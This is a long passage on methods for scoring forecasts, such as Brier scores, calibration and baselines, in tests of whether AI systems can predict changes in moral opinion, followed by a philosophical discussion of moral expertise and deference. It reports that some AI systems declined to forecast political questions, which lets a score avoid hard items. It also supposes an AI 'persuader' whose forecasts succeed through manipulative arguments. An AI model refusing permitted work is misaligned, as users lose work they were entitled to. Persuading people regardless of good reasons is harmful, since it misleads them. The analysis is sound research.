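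CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*y*) − 1{*y* ≥ *x*})² d*y* = E|*X* − *x*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

*F*(*y*) is the forecast probability of a result of *y* or lower, *x* is the actual result, and 1{*y* ≥ *x*} equals 1 when *y* is at least *x* and 0 otherwise. In the second version, *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the result, and the second subtracts some of that distance when the forecaster expressed uncertainty. If a forecaster gives only one number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery point out that researchers can therefore compare single-number forecasts directly with full distributions.

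For a bell-shaped (normal) forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, there is a formula. With *z* = (*x* − μ)/σ,

CRPS = σ [*z*(2Φ(*z*) − 1) + 2φ(*z*) − 1/√π]

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. Applied to forecasts centered on 36 percent, with a result of 34, it gives:

| Standard deviation of the forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|
| 0 (a single number) | 2.00 |
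| 1 point | 1.45 |
| 2 points | 1.20 |
| 4 points | 1.33 |
| 10 points | 2.50 |
| 17 points | about 4 |

A forecaster scores best when the stated uncertainty is about as large as the actual miss. The last row matters because the AI system also gave a 20 percent chance of a majority. A bell curve centered on 36 puts 20 percent of its area above 50 only if its standard deviation is about 17 points. With that curve, the AI system scores about 4, the same as the persistence baseline, which missed by 4 points. The AI system's central estimate missed by only half as much, but its wide uncertainty cancelled that advantage. A lopsided distribution, with most of its weight near 36 and a long upper tail, could have scored better. To avoid guessing the shape, the researcher should ask every forecaster for several points of the distribution, such as the values they think the result has a 90, 50 and 10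 percent chance of exceeding.

### An example with 40 verdicts

Suppose the researcher doesn't remove popular verdicts first and tests 40, of which 30 already have majority support and 10 are contested. Twenty years later, 29 of the 30 popular verdicts still have majority support, and 6 of the 10 contested ones have gained it.

The persistence baseline gives each popular verdict a 0.95 chance of majority support and each contested one 0.05. Using 1 and 0 instead would make its logarithmic score infinite. Three other forecasters also give 0.95 to the popular verdicts but differ on the ten contested ones. Two have no information about individual verdicts, so one gives all ten 0.5 and the other gives them all 0.6. The third distinguishes among them, giving 0.8 to six verdicts, five of which win a majority, and 0.2 to the other four, one of which does.

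| Forecaster | Directions right, all 40 | Brier, all 40 | Brier, contested 10 | Logarithmic, contested 10 | Skill against persistence, contested 10 | Skill against 0.5, contested 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 82.5% | 0.16 | 0.54 | 1.82 | 0 | −1.17 |
| 0.5 for each | – | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.6 for each | 87.5% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 92.5% | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

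Persistence gets 33 of 40 directions right, but 29 of those are popular verdicts that stayed popular. It gets only four of the ten contested verdicts right. Its overall Brier score is 0.16, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent. On the contested ten, however, it scores (6 × 0.95² + 4 × 0.05²)/10 = 0.54, much worse than 0.25.

The forecaster who says 0.6 every time scores (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. His forecast equals the overall rate, and Brier showed that no constant forecast can do better. But he can't tell which verdicts will succeed. The discerning forecaster often can, and she gets a better score of (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16.

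Her score on the ten hard verdicts is therefore the same as persistence's score on all 40, although she forecast far better. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations. If the AI system forecasts 40 verdicts and a panel of experts forecasts only the contested ten, the researcher should compare them on those ten.

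Sometimes forecasters have answered different questions, and the researcher can't go back and have them answer the same ones. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an adjustment for this case. It subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score, then adds back the average difficulty. The comparison is then only as good as the difficulty estimates. ForecastBench, a prominent test of AI forecasters, depends on such an adjustment. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the human "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered their questions in mid-2024, while AI systems now answer entirely different ones. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair.

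### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she gives an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained only half the time, and he concluded that they should adjust their scale.

Calibration is one of three parts of the Brier score, in a breakdown that statisticians attribute to Allan Murphy, a meteorologist. The researcher sorts the *N* verdicts into groups with the same forecast. In group *k*, *n* is the number of verdicts, *p* the forecast and *m* the share that won a majority. The overall share is *M*:

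Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*p* − *m*)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*m* − *M*)² + *M*(1 − *M*)

The first term is the calibration error. The second measures *discrimination*, how well the forecaster separates verdicts that will succeed from those that won't, and it lowers the score. The third depends only on the outcomes. For the ten contested verdicts:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome term | Brier score |
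|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.303 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.543 |
| 0.6 for each | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.24 | 0.160 |

The constant 0.6 forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about any particular verdict. The *Pitfalls* paper gives a clearer example, the election of a pope from 100 cardinals. Someone who gives every cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and half a percent to everyone else is less well calibrated, because 20 percent of the front-runners won instead of 10. The second forecast is still more useful, and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099). Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim as making forecasts as definite as possible while keeping them calibrated.

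Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that Brier score decompositions suit repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain. Moral verdicts are more varied, so a group of 80% forecasts might combine overconfident ones about abortion with underconfident ones about meat, and the errors could cancel.

Current AI systems with similar accuracy can also differ in calibration. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) had AI systems forecast 287 events in fields such as finance, health and politics, using only information published before July 2026. They report accuracy on the *Brier index*, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always saying 50 percent scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 57.5. But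 the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, with forecasts grouped into ten bands, was 0.058 for Astra and 0.110 for Opus.

The Brier index is easy to misread as the percentage of directions a forecaster got right. The discerning forecaster got 80 percent right, but her Brier score of 0.16 gives an index of 60. Kučinskas and colleagues, who proposed the index, first described it as strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers pointed out the error. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, so forecasters can expect a better score if they exaggerate their confidence. This incentive almost vanishes over many independent questions.

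A test with 40 verdicts can't measure calibration precisely. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20 of them an 80 percent chance of being endorsed, there is about a 95 percent chance that people will endorse between 13 and 19. An observed rate of 65 percent therefore doesn't prove overconfidence.

### Which baseline to beat

The discerning forecaster has a skill of 0.71 against persistence. Most of that advantage came from not being confidently wrong, since the forecaster who said 0.5 every time has a skill of 0.54 against the same baseline. The 0.71 therefore does not show that she removed most of the uncertainty. Her skill is 0.36 against a constant 0.5 and 0.33 against a constant 0.6.

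Which baseline is easier to beat depends on the test. In a two-year test, perhaps only one of ten contested verdicts would win a majority. Persistence would then score 0.09, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would still score 0.25. A forecaster who scored 0.15 would have a skill of 0.40 against the constant but −0.62 against persistence, so reporting only the first figure would make a poor forecaster look good.

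Brier's reference was the *base rate*, how often such events have happened before. In weather forecasting, this is the share of past days with rain. For moral verdicts, the researcher could use old surveys to find what share of opinions that started with, say, 30 to 50 percent support reached a majority over a similar period. Trend forecasts and the participants' self-forecasts are also baselines. She should include every baseline that a sensible person could have used when the forecasts were locked. The constant 0.6 doesn't qualify, because nobody knew the rate in advance, but it helps in interpreting the scores afterwards.

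The same problem affects claims about AI forecasting in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares the best AI systems with superforecasters. *The copier line*, a 2026 forum post, compares forecasters on the same benchmark with the market price they saw before answering. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. Both claims can be true, because an AI system could match the superforecasters and still do no better than if it had copied the price.

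Wang and colleagues compared AI forecasts with an easy baseline, a constant 0.5, and a hard one, the market price on the betting site Polymarket. Their best system removed about 31 percent of the constant forecast's squared error. On 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, the leading systems were about as accurate as the market price. These figures suggest that a skill of 0.36 against a constant 0.5 would be good on difficult questions, but they can't serve as a target for forecasts of moral opinion because the events resolved within a few months.

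A skill score can also bring back the incentive to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery explain that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. Suppose the baseline forecast for a single verdict is 5 percent. If no majority forms, the baseline's Brier score is only 0.0025, and dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error by the forecaster. A forecaster whose real estimate is 20 percent would maximize expected skill by reporting 0.07 percent. Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. The researcher should therefore average the Brier scores over all verdicts first and divide once, instead of averaging a separate skill score for each verdict.

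### How many verdicts a test needs

The discerning forecaster got 8 of the 10 contested directions right. Coin tosses would do at least that well 5.5 percent of the time, so ten verdicts are too few to show skill. If the forecaster had got 32 of 40 right, which is also 80 percent, the chance of coin tosses doing at least as well would be about 0.01 percent. Forty verdicts can therefore be enough if the skill is large.

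A coin flip is an easy baseline to beat. Since 6 of the 10 verdicts won a majority, someone who said "yes" to everything would have been right 60 percent of the time. A forecaster with a 60 percent chance of being right on each verdict would get 8 or more right 17 percent of the time. Testing many systems also makes a lucky high score more likely. If ten AI systems all guess by coin flip, there is a 43 percent chance that at least one gets 8 or more right.

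The Brier scores are also inconclusive. On the ten verdicts, the discerning forecaster beat a constant forecast of 0.5 by 0.09 per verdict, with a margin of error of about 0.16. If the same pattern held over 40 verdicts, the margin would be about 0.08, and the difference would barely exceed it. Detecting less skill takes far more verdicts, about 150 for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a forecaster who is right 60 percent of the time from a coin flip at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

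Close contests are common even in larger tests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by an average of 0.26 points per question on the forecasting platform Metaculus. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 93 percent of the time, because the scores varied so much between questions.

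These calculations assume that the verdicts are independent, which they rarely are. If public opinion becomes more liberal, verdicts on abortion, divorce and same-sex relations may gain support together. A forecaster can then get many verdicts right with one correct guess about the general trend. In the extreme case, all 40 rise or fall together, and someone with no knowledge has an even chance of getting all 40 right.

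Statisticians express this as an effective number of verdicts. If *n* verdicts fall into topics of *m* verdicts each, and ρ is the correlation between scores within a topic, then

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

For 40 verdicts in eight topics of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each topic, the effective number of independent verdicts is about 13. If all 40 share a single influence and the correlation is 0.1, the effective number is about 8, and even a thousand such verdicts would count as fewer than ten. Adding verdicts on new topics helps much more than adding verdicts on the same ones. To account for this correlation in the margin of error, the researcher can recompute the score many times on random samples of whole topics instead of individual verdicts.

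Correlated verdicts also favor gamblers. Suppose 20 contested verdicts will all win a majority if one party governs and all fail if the other does, and each party has an even chance. An honest forecaster gives each verdict a probability of 0.5 and is certain to score 0.25. A gambler who gives each 0.9 scores either 0.01 or 0.81, which averages 0.41. The gambler does worse on average but has a 50 percent chance of finishing far ahead. If many AI systems enter a test, the winner will probably be a gambler. The *Pitfalls* paper quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted structuring the answers to maximize the chance of winning. It recommends scoring forecasters over several separate periods with different starting dates, since a gambler is unlikely to be lucky every time.

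### How survey noise limits the score

Even a forecaster who knew the true state of opinion would not get a perfect score. If exactly 52 percent of the country agrees with a verdict in 2029, a random sample of 1,000 people will show majority support about 90 percent of the time. The best possible forecast is therefore 0.9, with an expected Brier score of 0.09. If true support is exactly 50 percent, the best expected score is 0.25.

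Noise also limits the skill score for percentages. In the meat example, the switching of individual answers adds about 1.8 squared points to everybody's expected error. If opinion really moves by a distance *d*, persistence has an expected squared error of *d*² + 1.8, and a perfect forecaster of the true change has 1.8. The highest skill that anyone can expect is therefore *d*²/(*d*² + 1.8):

| Real change in agreement | Highest expected skill |
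|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.36 |
| 2 points | 0.69 |
| 4 points | 0.90 |

If opinion barely moves during a test, a skill of 0.2 may be more than half of what was possible. The same applies to the skill of about 0.26 in Strimling and colleagues' two-year back-test.

The limit is lower for individual answers. If people give the opposite of their settled view 7.6 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, a forecaster who knew every participant's settled view would have an expected Brier score of about 0.07. The persistence baseline scored 0.18 on individual answers to the meat verdict, so the highest possible skill is about 0.6. The researcher can estimate these limits from the repeat-test group before she locks the forecasts. If the highest possible skill is very low, she should choose a longer horizon or a larger sample.

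### Choices to fix before the results arrive

The scoring script in the locked record should settle the following points:

1. Which verdicts the main score covers. For an AI system's moral insight, these would be the contested ones, with the popular ones in a separate table.
2. Which probability stands for "no change". The choice between 0.05 and 0 for the persistence forecast can change the result.
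3. What happens when a forecaster gives no answer.
4. How to group the verdicts by topic when calculating margins of error, and how to group the forecasts when checking calibration.
5. Which forecasters will appear in the results. If she tests twelve AI systems, she has to report all twelve.

Readers who didn't take part can detect the common misuses. Misleading headline accuracy is the easiest to spot. The discerning forecaster could report that she got 92.5 percent of the 40 verdicts right, but someone who predicted majority endorsement for every verdict would have got 87.5 percent. When a report gives only one baseline, readers should use the published outcomes and the first survey to work out how a constant forecast of 0.5 and a forecast of no change would have scored.

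Dropped verdicts are harder to notice and can matter more. If the discerning forecaster leaves out one of her two misses, her Brier score on the contested verdicts falls from 0.16 to 0.11, and her skill against a constant 0.5 rises from 0.36 to 0.57. Such omissions can be unintentional. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to forecast some questions, mostly political ones, and the researchers scored each system on the questions it had answered. An AI system might similarly decline to forecast opinion on abortion. The researcher can avoid the problem by entering the persistence forecast wherever an answer is missing, so that refusing earns no skill and doesn't remove a hard verdict from the score. She may also have to cancel a question, such as the one about factory farms, if a new law changes its meaning. But countries tend to pass such laws when opinion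 is moving, so canceling would remove the verdicts on which the persistence baseline does worst. She can publish the score with and without the canceled verdicts.

A subtler misuse is to score only the questions that have already settled. Suppose the question for each of 40 verdicts is "Will a majority agree in any survey before 2047?" By 2032, three verdicts have reached a majority and settled as "yes", but none can settle as "no" until 2047. If the researcher publishes a score then, a forecaster who gave every verdict 0.9 gets 0.01, which is nearly perfect, though the other 37 forecasts may turn out to be wrong. The *Pitfalls* paper reports that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one well-known forecasting set had this flaw, and that in another set at least 10 percent were trivial to answer for anyone who knew they had already settled. It recommends scoring a question only once either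 answer could have been confirmed. If every verdict has a fixed survey date, as in the meat test, all the questions settle together. A researcher who wants results sooner can add separate questions with earlier dates and lock a forecast for each.

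## What a good forecasting record would and would not justify

Suppose an AI system locked forecasts on 40 contested verdicts, got the direction right on 32 of them, and beat every baseline, including persistence and the participants' self-forecasts. Someone then asks it a new question, whether it is wrong to farm octopuses for food. The system says it is, and gives an 80 percent chance that most people will agree after reflection, although most disagree today.

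No AI system has such a record yet, so one can only ask what it would be worth. The argument for taking the octopus verdict seriously goes like this:

1. The system forecasts later endorsement well.
2. Endorsement after good reflection is evidence that a verdict is right.
3. The octopus verdict resembles the verdicts in the test.
4. The octopus verdict therefore deserves some weight now, before people have reflected on it.

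### What the hits consist of

The system could have earned all 32 hits by correctly forecasting that most people would keep rejecting its verdicts. It would then be a good forecaster, but most people would have rejected its verdicts after reflection all 32 times. When the system forecasts that people will come to agree with a new verdict, the relevant record is its past forecasts of agreement. If it forecast majority agreement with 20 verdicts and was right about 16, its success rate is 80 percent, but with only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent.

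A forecaster can also correctly predict a change that it judges wrong. An AI system that judges same-sex relations morally acceptable might have forecast that Americans' acceptance of them would fall in 2024. The correct forecast would have shown that the system understood American opinion, but it would not have been a reason for the system to change its verdict.

The record therefore supports the octopus verdict only because the system also forecasts that people will accept it. If the system had called octopus farming wrong and predicted that hardly anyone would ever agree, the same record would count slightly against the verdict. This is awkward, because the argument gives the least support to the verdicts that are furthest ahead of their time.

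### Being ahead of later opinion

In *Future-proof ethics*, Karnofsky (2022) argues for making ethical decisions that will look better in hindsight than those based on conventional wisdom. He quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on practices that people once accepted or even considered duties, such as beating one's wife and hanging people for homosexuality. Most people get their sense of right and wrong from those around them, and Karnofsky argues that this method has gone badly wrong many times and carries the same basic risk today.

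Several readers of *Future-proof ethics* replied that morals may change without improving. One imagined telling a man from 1400 about modern sexual norms. He would think the future was wicked and something to avoid, and a correct forecast would not change his mind. Another pointed out that people see progress in history because past morals have moved closer to their own, so people in the past would have seen the same changes as decline.

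Karnofsky gives a partial answer in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*. He counts a future change as progress only if the reader would consider it progress, for instance because it comes closer to an objective truth or results from better knowledge and reasoning. This definition is sensible, but a survey can't apply it. The second survey in the meat test counts a person who agrees because she learned how hens live the same way as a person who agrees because her friends do.

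Another reader gave reasons to expect later opinion to be better on average. People know more than they used to and no longer believe in witches, for example, and they can see how earlier moral ideas, including Nazism, turned out. These reasons apply best when new information causes opinion to change. The researcher can check for this by asking participants factual questions about factory farms at both dates. If the people who came to agree are mostly those who learned something, their agreement is better evidence for the verdict than if they had learned nothing.

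How much a forecast should change anyone's mind depends on how well reflection separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Suppose an outsider initially gives the octopus verdict a 20 percent chance of being right. The AI system's forecasts are calibrated, and they bear on the verdict only through what they reveal about later endorsement. The table shows her new estimate after she hears the system's 80 percent forecast:

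| Verdicts that people endorse after reflection | Chance the verdict is right if people endorse it | Chance it is right if they don't | After an 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of right ones, 20% of wrong ones | 43% | 11% | 37% |
| 40% of right ones, 30% of wrong ones | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| 30% of both | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of right ones, 40% of wrong ones | 11% | 25% | 14% |

In the third row, people's opinions after reflection are unrelated to the truth, so even a perfect forecaster would give the outsider no reason to change her estimate. In the last row, reflection leads people away from the truth, perhaps because it gives them time to find excuses for what they want to do, so the forecast lowers her estimate. The forecasting record is the same in all four rows, so she can't use it to work out which row she is in.

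### Identifying a moral expert

A version of this problem in philosophy is much older than AI. An expert in ethics doesn't need other people's moral advice, and people who do need it usually can't check whether the advice is correct, so they can't tell a real expert from a confident impostor.

In *Are there moral experts?*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the philosopher Sarah McGrath explained why the problem is special to ethics. People often accept someone's moral opinion because that person has more facts, as when students believe a historian about which Nazi committed the worst crimes. McGrath calls this *impure* deference, and nobody finds it strange. In *pure* deference, one person adopts another's view only because she thinks the other has better moral judgment. McGrath's example is a man who knows all about factory farming and to whom eating meat seems fine,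 but who believes it is wrong because his wife says so. This seems odd, though nobody would find it odd if he turned left because his wife has a better sense of direction.

McGrath thinks moral questions have objective answers, so she sees nothing wrong in principle with deferring to someone who is better at finding them. The difficulty is identifying that person. A man can test his wife's sense of direction by seeing whether they reach their destination, but he has no similar way to check her claim that eating meat is wrong.

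According to Cholbi's *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), moral experts know which moral claims are true, whereas a sociologist or psychologist may know only which claims people accept and why. By this definition, a good record of forecasting endorsement shows expertise in psychology. Cholbi also explains why a comparison with science doesn't remove the difficulty. Physicists who disagree about theories can still trust each other's predictions because they agree on what the instruments show. But people consult moral experts on questions where judgments about particular cases, the moral equivalent of instrument readings, are themselves in dispute.

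Forecasting endorsement is better than having no check, because everyone can see whether 34 or 52 percent of participants agreed. But that percentage is evidence about moral questions, such as those concerning meat or octopuses, only if the reflection procedure tends to lead people towards right answers. To choose such a procedure, the researcher needs to know what good moral reflection is, and she has no answer key for that either. So forecasting replaces the problem of identifying a moral expert with that of identifying a good reflection procedure.

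This might still be progress. People who disagree about meat may agree that people are better placed to judge after they have heard both sides, learned the facts and had time to think. The researcher could ask supporters and opponents of each verdict to design the procedure together and lock it before either side knows the result. If they can't agree on one, a good forecasting record will persuade only the side that likes the procedure.

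The goal of reflection is also in some doubt. Many philosophers describe it as *reflective equilibrium*, the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgments about cases until they fit together. In her book *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath doubts that this method, on a standard understanding, explains how people get moral knowledge in the first place. *Where does moral knowledge come from?*, a commentary on the book, agrees with her criticism. Someone who begins with bad judgments may end up with a consistent set of bad judgments.

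### Reflection that ends in different places

Later endorsement matters most under idealizing subjectivism, the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value under ideal conditions, such as having full information. Carlsmith (2021) found the view attractive but argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that it can't give people the authoritative standard they hope for.

The main difficulty is that there are many ways to idealize a person, and they may lead to different values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her ideal self has read every book, then that self is an egoist. She might conclude that the novel is a kind of brainwashing or that it reveals something she is missing, and after reading it she would think it had revealed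 something. Carlsmith points out that she can forecast her later view accurately and still not know which description is right.

The order of experiences may matter too. Someone who hears about the suffering of octopuses before the livelihoods of fishing families may end up with a different view from someone who hears about them in the opposite order. Carlsmith also warns that a reflection procedure can easily lead participants to approve of it. People who have changed their minds usually think that whatever changed them was a good influence, so the researcher learns little by asking participants afterwards whether the procedure was fair. She should ask before it begins, and ask people who did not take part.

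A method of persuasion may be illegitimate if it would have worked equally well for any conclusion, a test Carlsmith credits to discussion with Carl Shulman. The experiment in which an AI system argues for a verdict with one group and against it with another applies this test. The test can miss some illegitimate persuasion, because Carlsmith's novel might work only for egoism. In that case no one could write an equally effective novel for altruism, and the egoist novel would pass. The test would also condemn some influences that most people accept, such as the way children become attached to whatever town they grow up in.

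The researcher can at least measure how much the path matters. She randomly assigns participants to several reflection procedures and compares the results, as in this invented example:

| Verdict | First survey | Two years of ordinary life | Reading essays | Group discussion | Visiting a farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying factory-farmed meat is wrong | 30% | 34% | 52% | 41% | 63% |
| Buying a puppy from a breeder who neglects the dogs is wrong | 45% | 56% | 58% | 55% | 59% |

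A majority endorses the verdict about puppies whichever path people take, but a majority endorses the meat verdict only among people who read essays or visit a farm. Whether those people saw more clearly or merely got upset is the same moral dispute as before, and a forecaster could predict all ten figures exactly without helping to settle it.

Carlsmith allows that many different procedures might lead to roughly the same conclusions, or that most might at least agree on some things. Such agreement would be the best available sign that an outcome doesn't depend on the researcher's choices. But the procedures could still share a bias, since they would all use people from the same society.

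### Good reasons or knowledge of people

Two very different systems can produce the same forecasting record. One identifies which verdicts are supported by good moral reasons and forecasts that people will come to accept them. The other bases its forecasts on what persuades people, whether or not the reasons are good.

Suppose that participants read arguments written by the AI system. A reasoner's forecasts succeed because its arguments are good, while a persuader's succeed because its arguments are persuasive, whether or not they are good. If either kind of system would get 80 percent of its forecasts right, either would have about a 16 percent chance of getting exactly 32 of 40 right, so that record doesn't favor one over the other.

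Now suppose that participants reflect without any help from AI. The reasoner still gets 80 percent right, because people notice good reasons by themselves, while the persuader drops to 55 percent. To compare the two explanations, one divides the probability of the record under one by its probability under the other:

(0.80/0.55)³² × (0.20/0.45)⁸ ≈ 245

A record of 32 hits in 40 is about 245 times as likely if the system is a reasoner as if it is a persuader. Someone who thought a persuader ten times as likely as a reasoner before the test should afterward think a reasoner about 25 times as likely as a persuader. A record of 22 hits in 40 would instead favor the persuader by about 570 to 1.

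The ratio of 245 holds only if the 40 verdicts are independent. If they come in topics of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each topic, they carry about as much information as 13 independent verdicts, and the ratio falls to about 6. The ratio also depends on how often the persuader would be right without its arguments. If it would still be right 70 percent of the time, the ratio is about 3 even when the verdicts are independent.

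A third kind of system, the pollster, would get 80 percent right in both conditions without recognizing any moral reasons. It predicts how people's opinions change, which it may have learned to do from survey trends. Counting correct forecasts after unaided reflection can't distinguish a pollster from a reasoner, but the comparison claims can help. If a system recognizes good reasons, and reflection makes people responsive to them, its contested verdicts should gain more support than the equally unpopular claims it rejects. A pollster's verdicts would have no such advantage unless it had chosen them to match the trend.

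One question McGrath (2023) lists in a summary of *Moral Knowledge* is how far empirical discoveries about the origins of moral views can debunk them. A finding that participants changed their minds because of flattery or a flood of dubious statistics would debunk their later endorsement, however accurately the system had forecast it.

### A poor record

A poor forecasting record is even weaker evidence against a verdict than a good record is for one. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalization of homosexual acts. *Future-proof ethics* presents him as evidence that his approach to ethics, which counts the pleasure and suffering of everyone able to feel them, was ahead of its time.

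Suppose an opponent of slavery in 1790 had given a 90 percent chance that most voters in the American South would condemn it by 1800, and had made the same forecast for 1810 and 1820. Each forecast would have a Brier score of 0.81, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. A slaveholder who predicted no change would have scored close to 0. The opponent was right about slavery, even though he knew little about how fast his contemporaries would change their minds.

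His poor record would have been a fair reason to ignore his next forecast but not to dismiss his verdict, because the case against slavery didn't depend on what voters would think in 1820. Failure to persuade people can be weak evidence against a verdict if the people have reflected well, as in the first row of the earlier table, where the outsider's estimate falls from 20 to 11 percent. But Southern voters had strong financial reasons not to reflect well, and a survey of voters would have excluded enslaved people. The meat test similarly excludes the animals, since only people who may eat them can answer it.

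Bentham's own record has the opposite problem, because it may have been selected for success. One reader of *Future-proof ethics* wondered whether the most famous utilitarians, who judge actions by how much good they do for everyone, are famous partly because their ideas won. The reader gave the counterexample of James Fitzjames Stephen, a utilitarian judge who attacked John Stuart Mill's defense of women's rights. A locked record avoids this selection because the researcher has to count failed forecasts along with successful ones.

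### Whether the next verdict resembles the old ones

The octopus verdict came from somebody's question, not from the rule that selected the 40 verdicts in the test. This matters because people are likely to consult an AI system about moral questions they find unusually hard or new, while the test kept only questions on which the system gave a stable answer.

The topic also matters. Cholbi notes that moral expertise may be specific to one domain, so someone whose advice on the ethics of war is reliable may be no better than average on other questions. The octopus verdict is close to the meat verdict and probably to a few others in the test, but a verdict on whether people may delete a conscious computer program is not close to any of them, and old surveys wouldn't contain anything similar.

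The researcher can't fix this by looking only at the most relevant topic, because it would contain too few verdicts. Suppose the 40 verdicts fall into eight topics of five each. Someone who guesses by coin flip has about a 3 percent chance of getting all five right in a particular topic, but about a 22 percent chance of doing so in at least one of the eight. So if a developer advertised the system's perfect record on animal ethics, that record might be due to luck.

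The record also covers only one version of the system and one time horizon. A new version may give different verdicts, so it needs its own test, although it may deserve some credit if it was built similarly and gives the same answers to the old questions. Success over two years is weak evidence of success over twenty, because two-year forecasts succeed mainly by getting small drifts in opinion right. Over twenty years, a forecaster also has to cope with reversals and with arguments nobody has thought of yet.

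### Moral deference

Even if all the premises held, some philosophers would object to accepting a moral verdict on anyone's authority. According to *A plea for moral deference*, the most basic objection is that moral expertise does not exist. Most philosophers seem to disagree. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports that the vast majority of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries believe that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they differ about what it consists of. Philosophers have an obvious interest in believing this, since it credits their own training.

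A stronger objection is that the man who gave up meat because of his wife doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong. He couldn't explain it to his children or work out what it implies about eggs. Citing an AI system's good record would be no better as an explanation. Cholbi thinks that people usually consult a moral expert because they lack this kind of understanding, so an expert who can't supply reasons isn't giving them what they need. He also argues that an expert who believes there are no general moral principles to cite, however knowledgeable, would leave people unsure how far to trust the advice. A forecasting record could give them some confidence in such an expert, but it wouldn't give them the reasons.

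Defenders of deference can reply that patients take medicine without understanding how it works. If someone's decision could seriously harm others, it seems self-indulgent to reject a more reliable judgment just to make the decision her own. Defenders also point to cases where deferring is plainly right, such as those involving young children, emergencies or people whose interests distort their judgment. McGrath mentions Montaigne's advice to ask a passing stranger when in a quarrel. Someone who eats meat every day is arguably in a similar position when she judges the verdict on eating meat. An AI system doesn't eat meat, although its developer may have customers who don't want to hear that eating it is wrong.

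*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests a different explanation. Deferring to someone on a moral question may seem suspicious for the same reason as deferring to a peer, someone in no better position to judge than oneself. In McGrath's example, two people are looking out of the same window and one asks the other what the weather is like. If so, evidence that an AI system judges better than its users would make deference less suspicious. But 32 good forecasts show only that the system is better than its users at predicting opinion. The users might still judge the question of octopuses as well as the system does, or better.

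Sceptics of deference have no tested record for their own moral judgment either. McGrath has argued, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) and earlier work, that disagreement should trouble people more than it does. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014), Sherman takes her arguments to imply that he can't regard his own moral judgment as more credible than other people's, and he challenges those arguments. If McGrath is right, a person who rejects the octopus verdict because it conflicts with her intuition is relying on something no better tested than the AI system.

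Cholbi raises a political difficulty that a good record would make worse. Liberal democracies rely on experts, but they also respect people's freedom to hold different values, so they are reluctant to give anyone special authority in ethics. A single AI system could advise far more people than any philosopher has. If it is wrong about how to treat octopuses, millions of people could make the same mistake, and fewer people would be left to notice it.

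These objections apply mainly to someone who believes a verdict because the system gave it, and much less to someone who treats the verdict as a reason to look into octopus farming.

### What reliance a record could support

The weight a verdict deserves depends on what people would do with it. If acting on a right verdict gains *G* and acting on a wrong one loses *L*, acting is worthwhile when the chance that the verdict is right exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). The gains and losses here are invented:

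| Decision about octopus farming | Gain if the verdict is right | Loss if it is wrong | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a public deliberation | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Take octopus off a university's menu for a year | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Destroy the farms and ban the trade for good | 3 | 10 | 77% |

The outsider in the first row of the earlier table went from 20 to 37 percent after the forecast. She would have supported a deliberation even without it. At 37 percent she would also support changing the menu, but she is still far below the threshold for a permanent ban. If she had accepted the figures in the second row instead, she would have reached only 24 percent, which is too low to support changing the menu.

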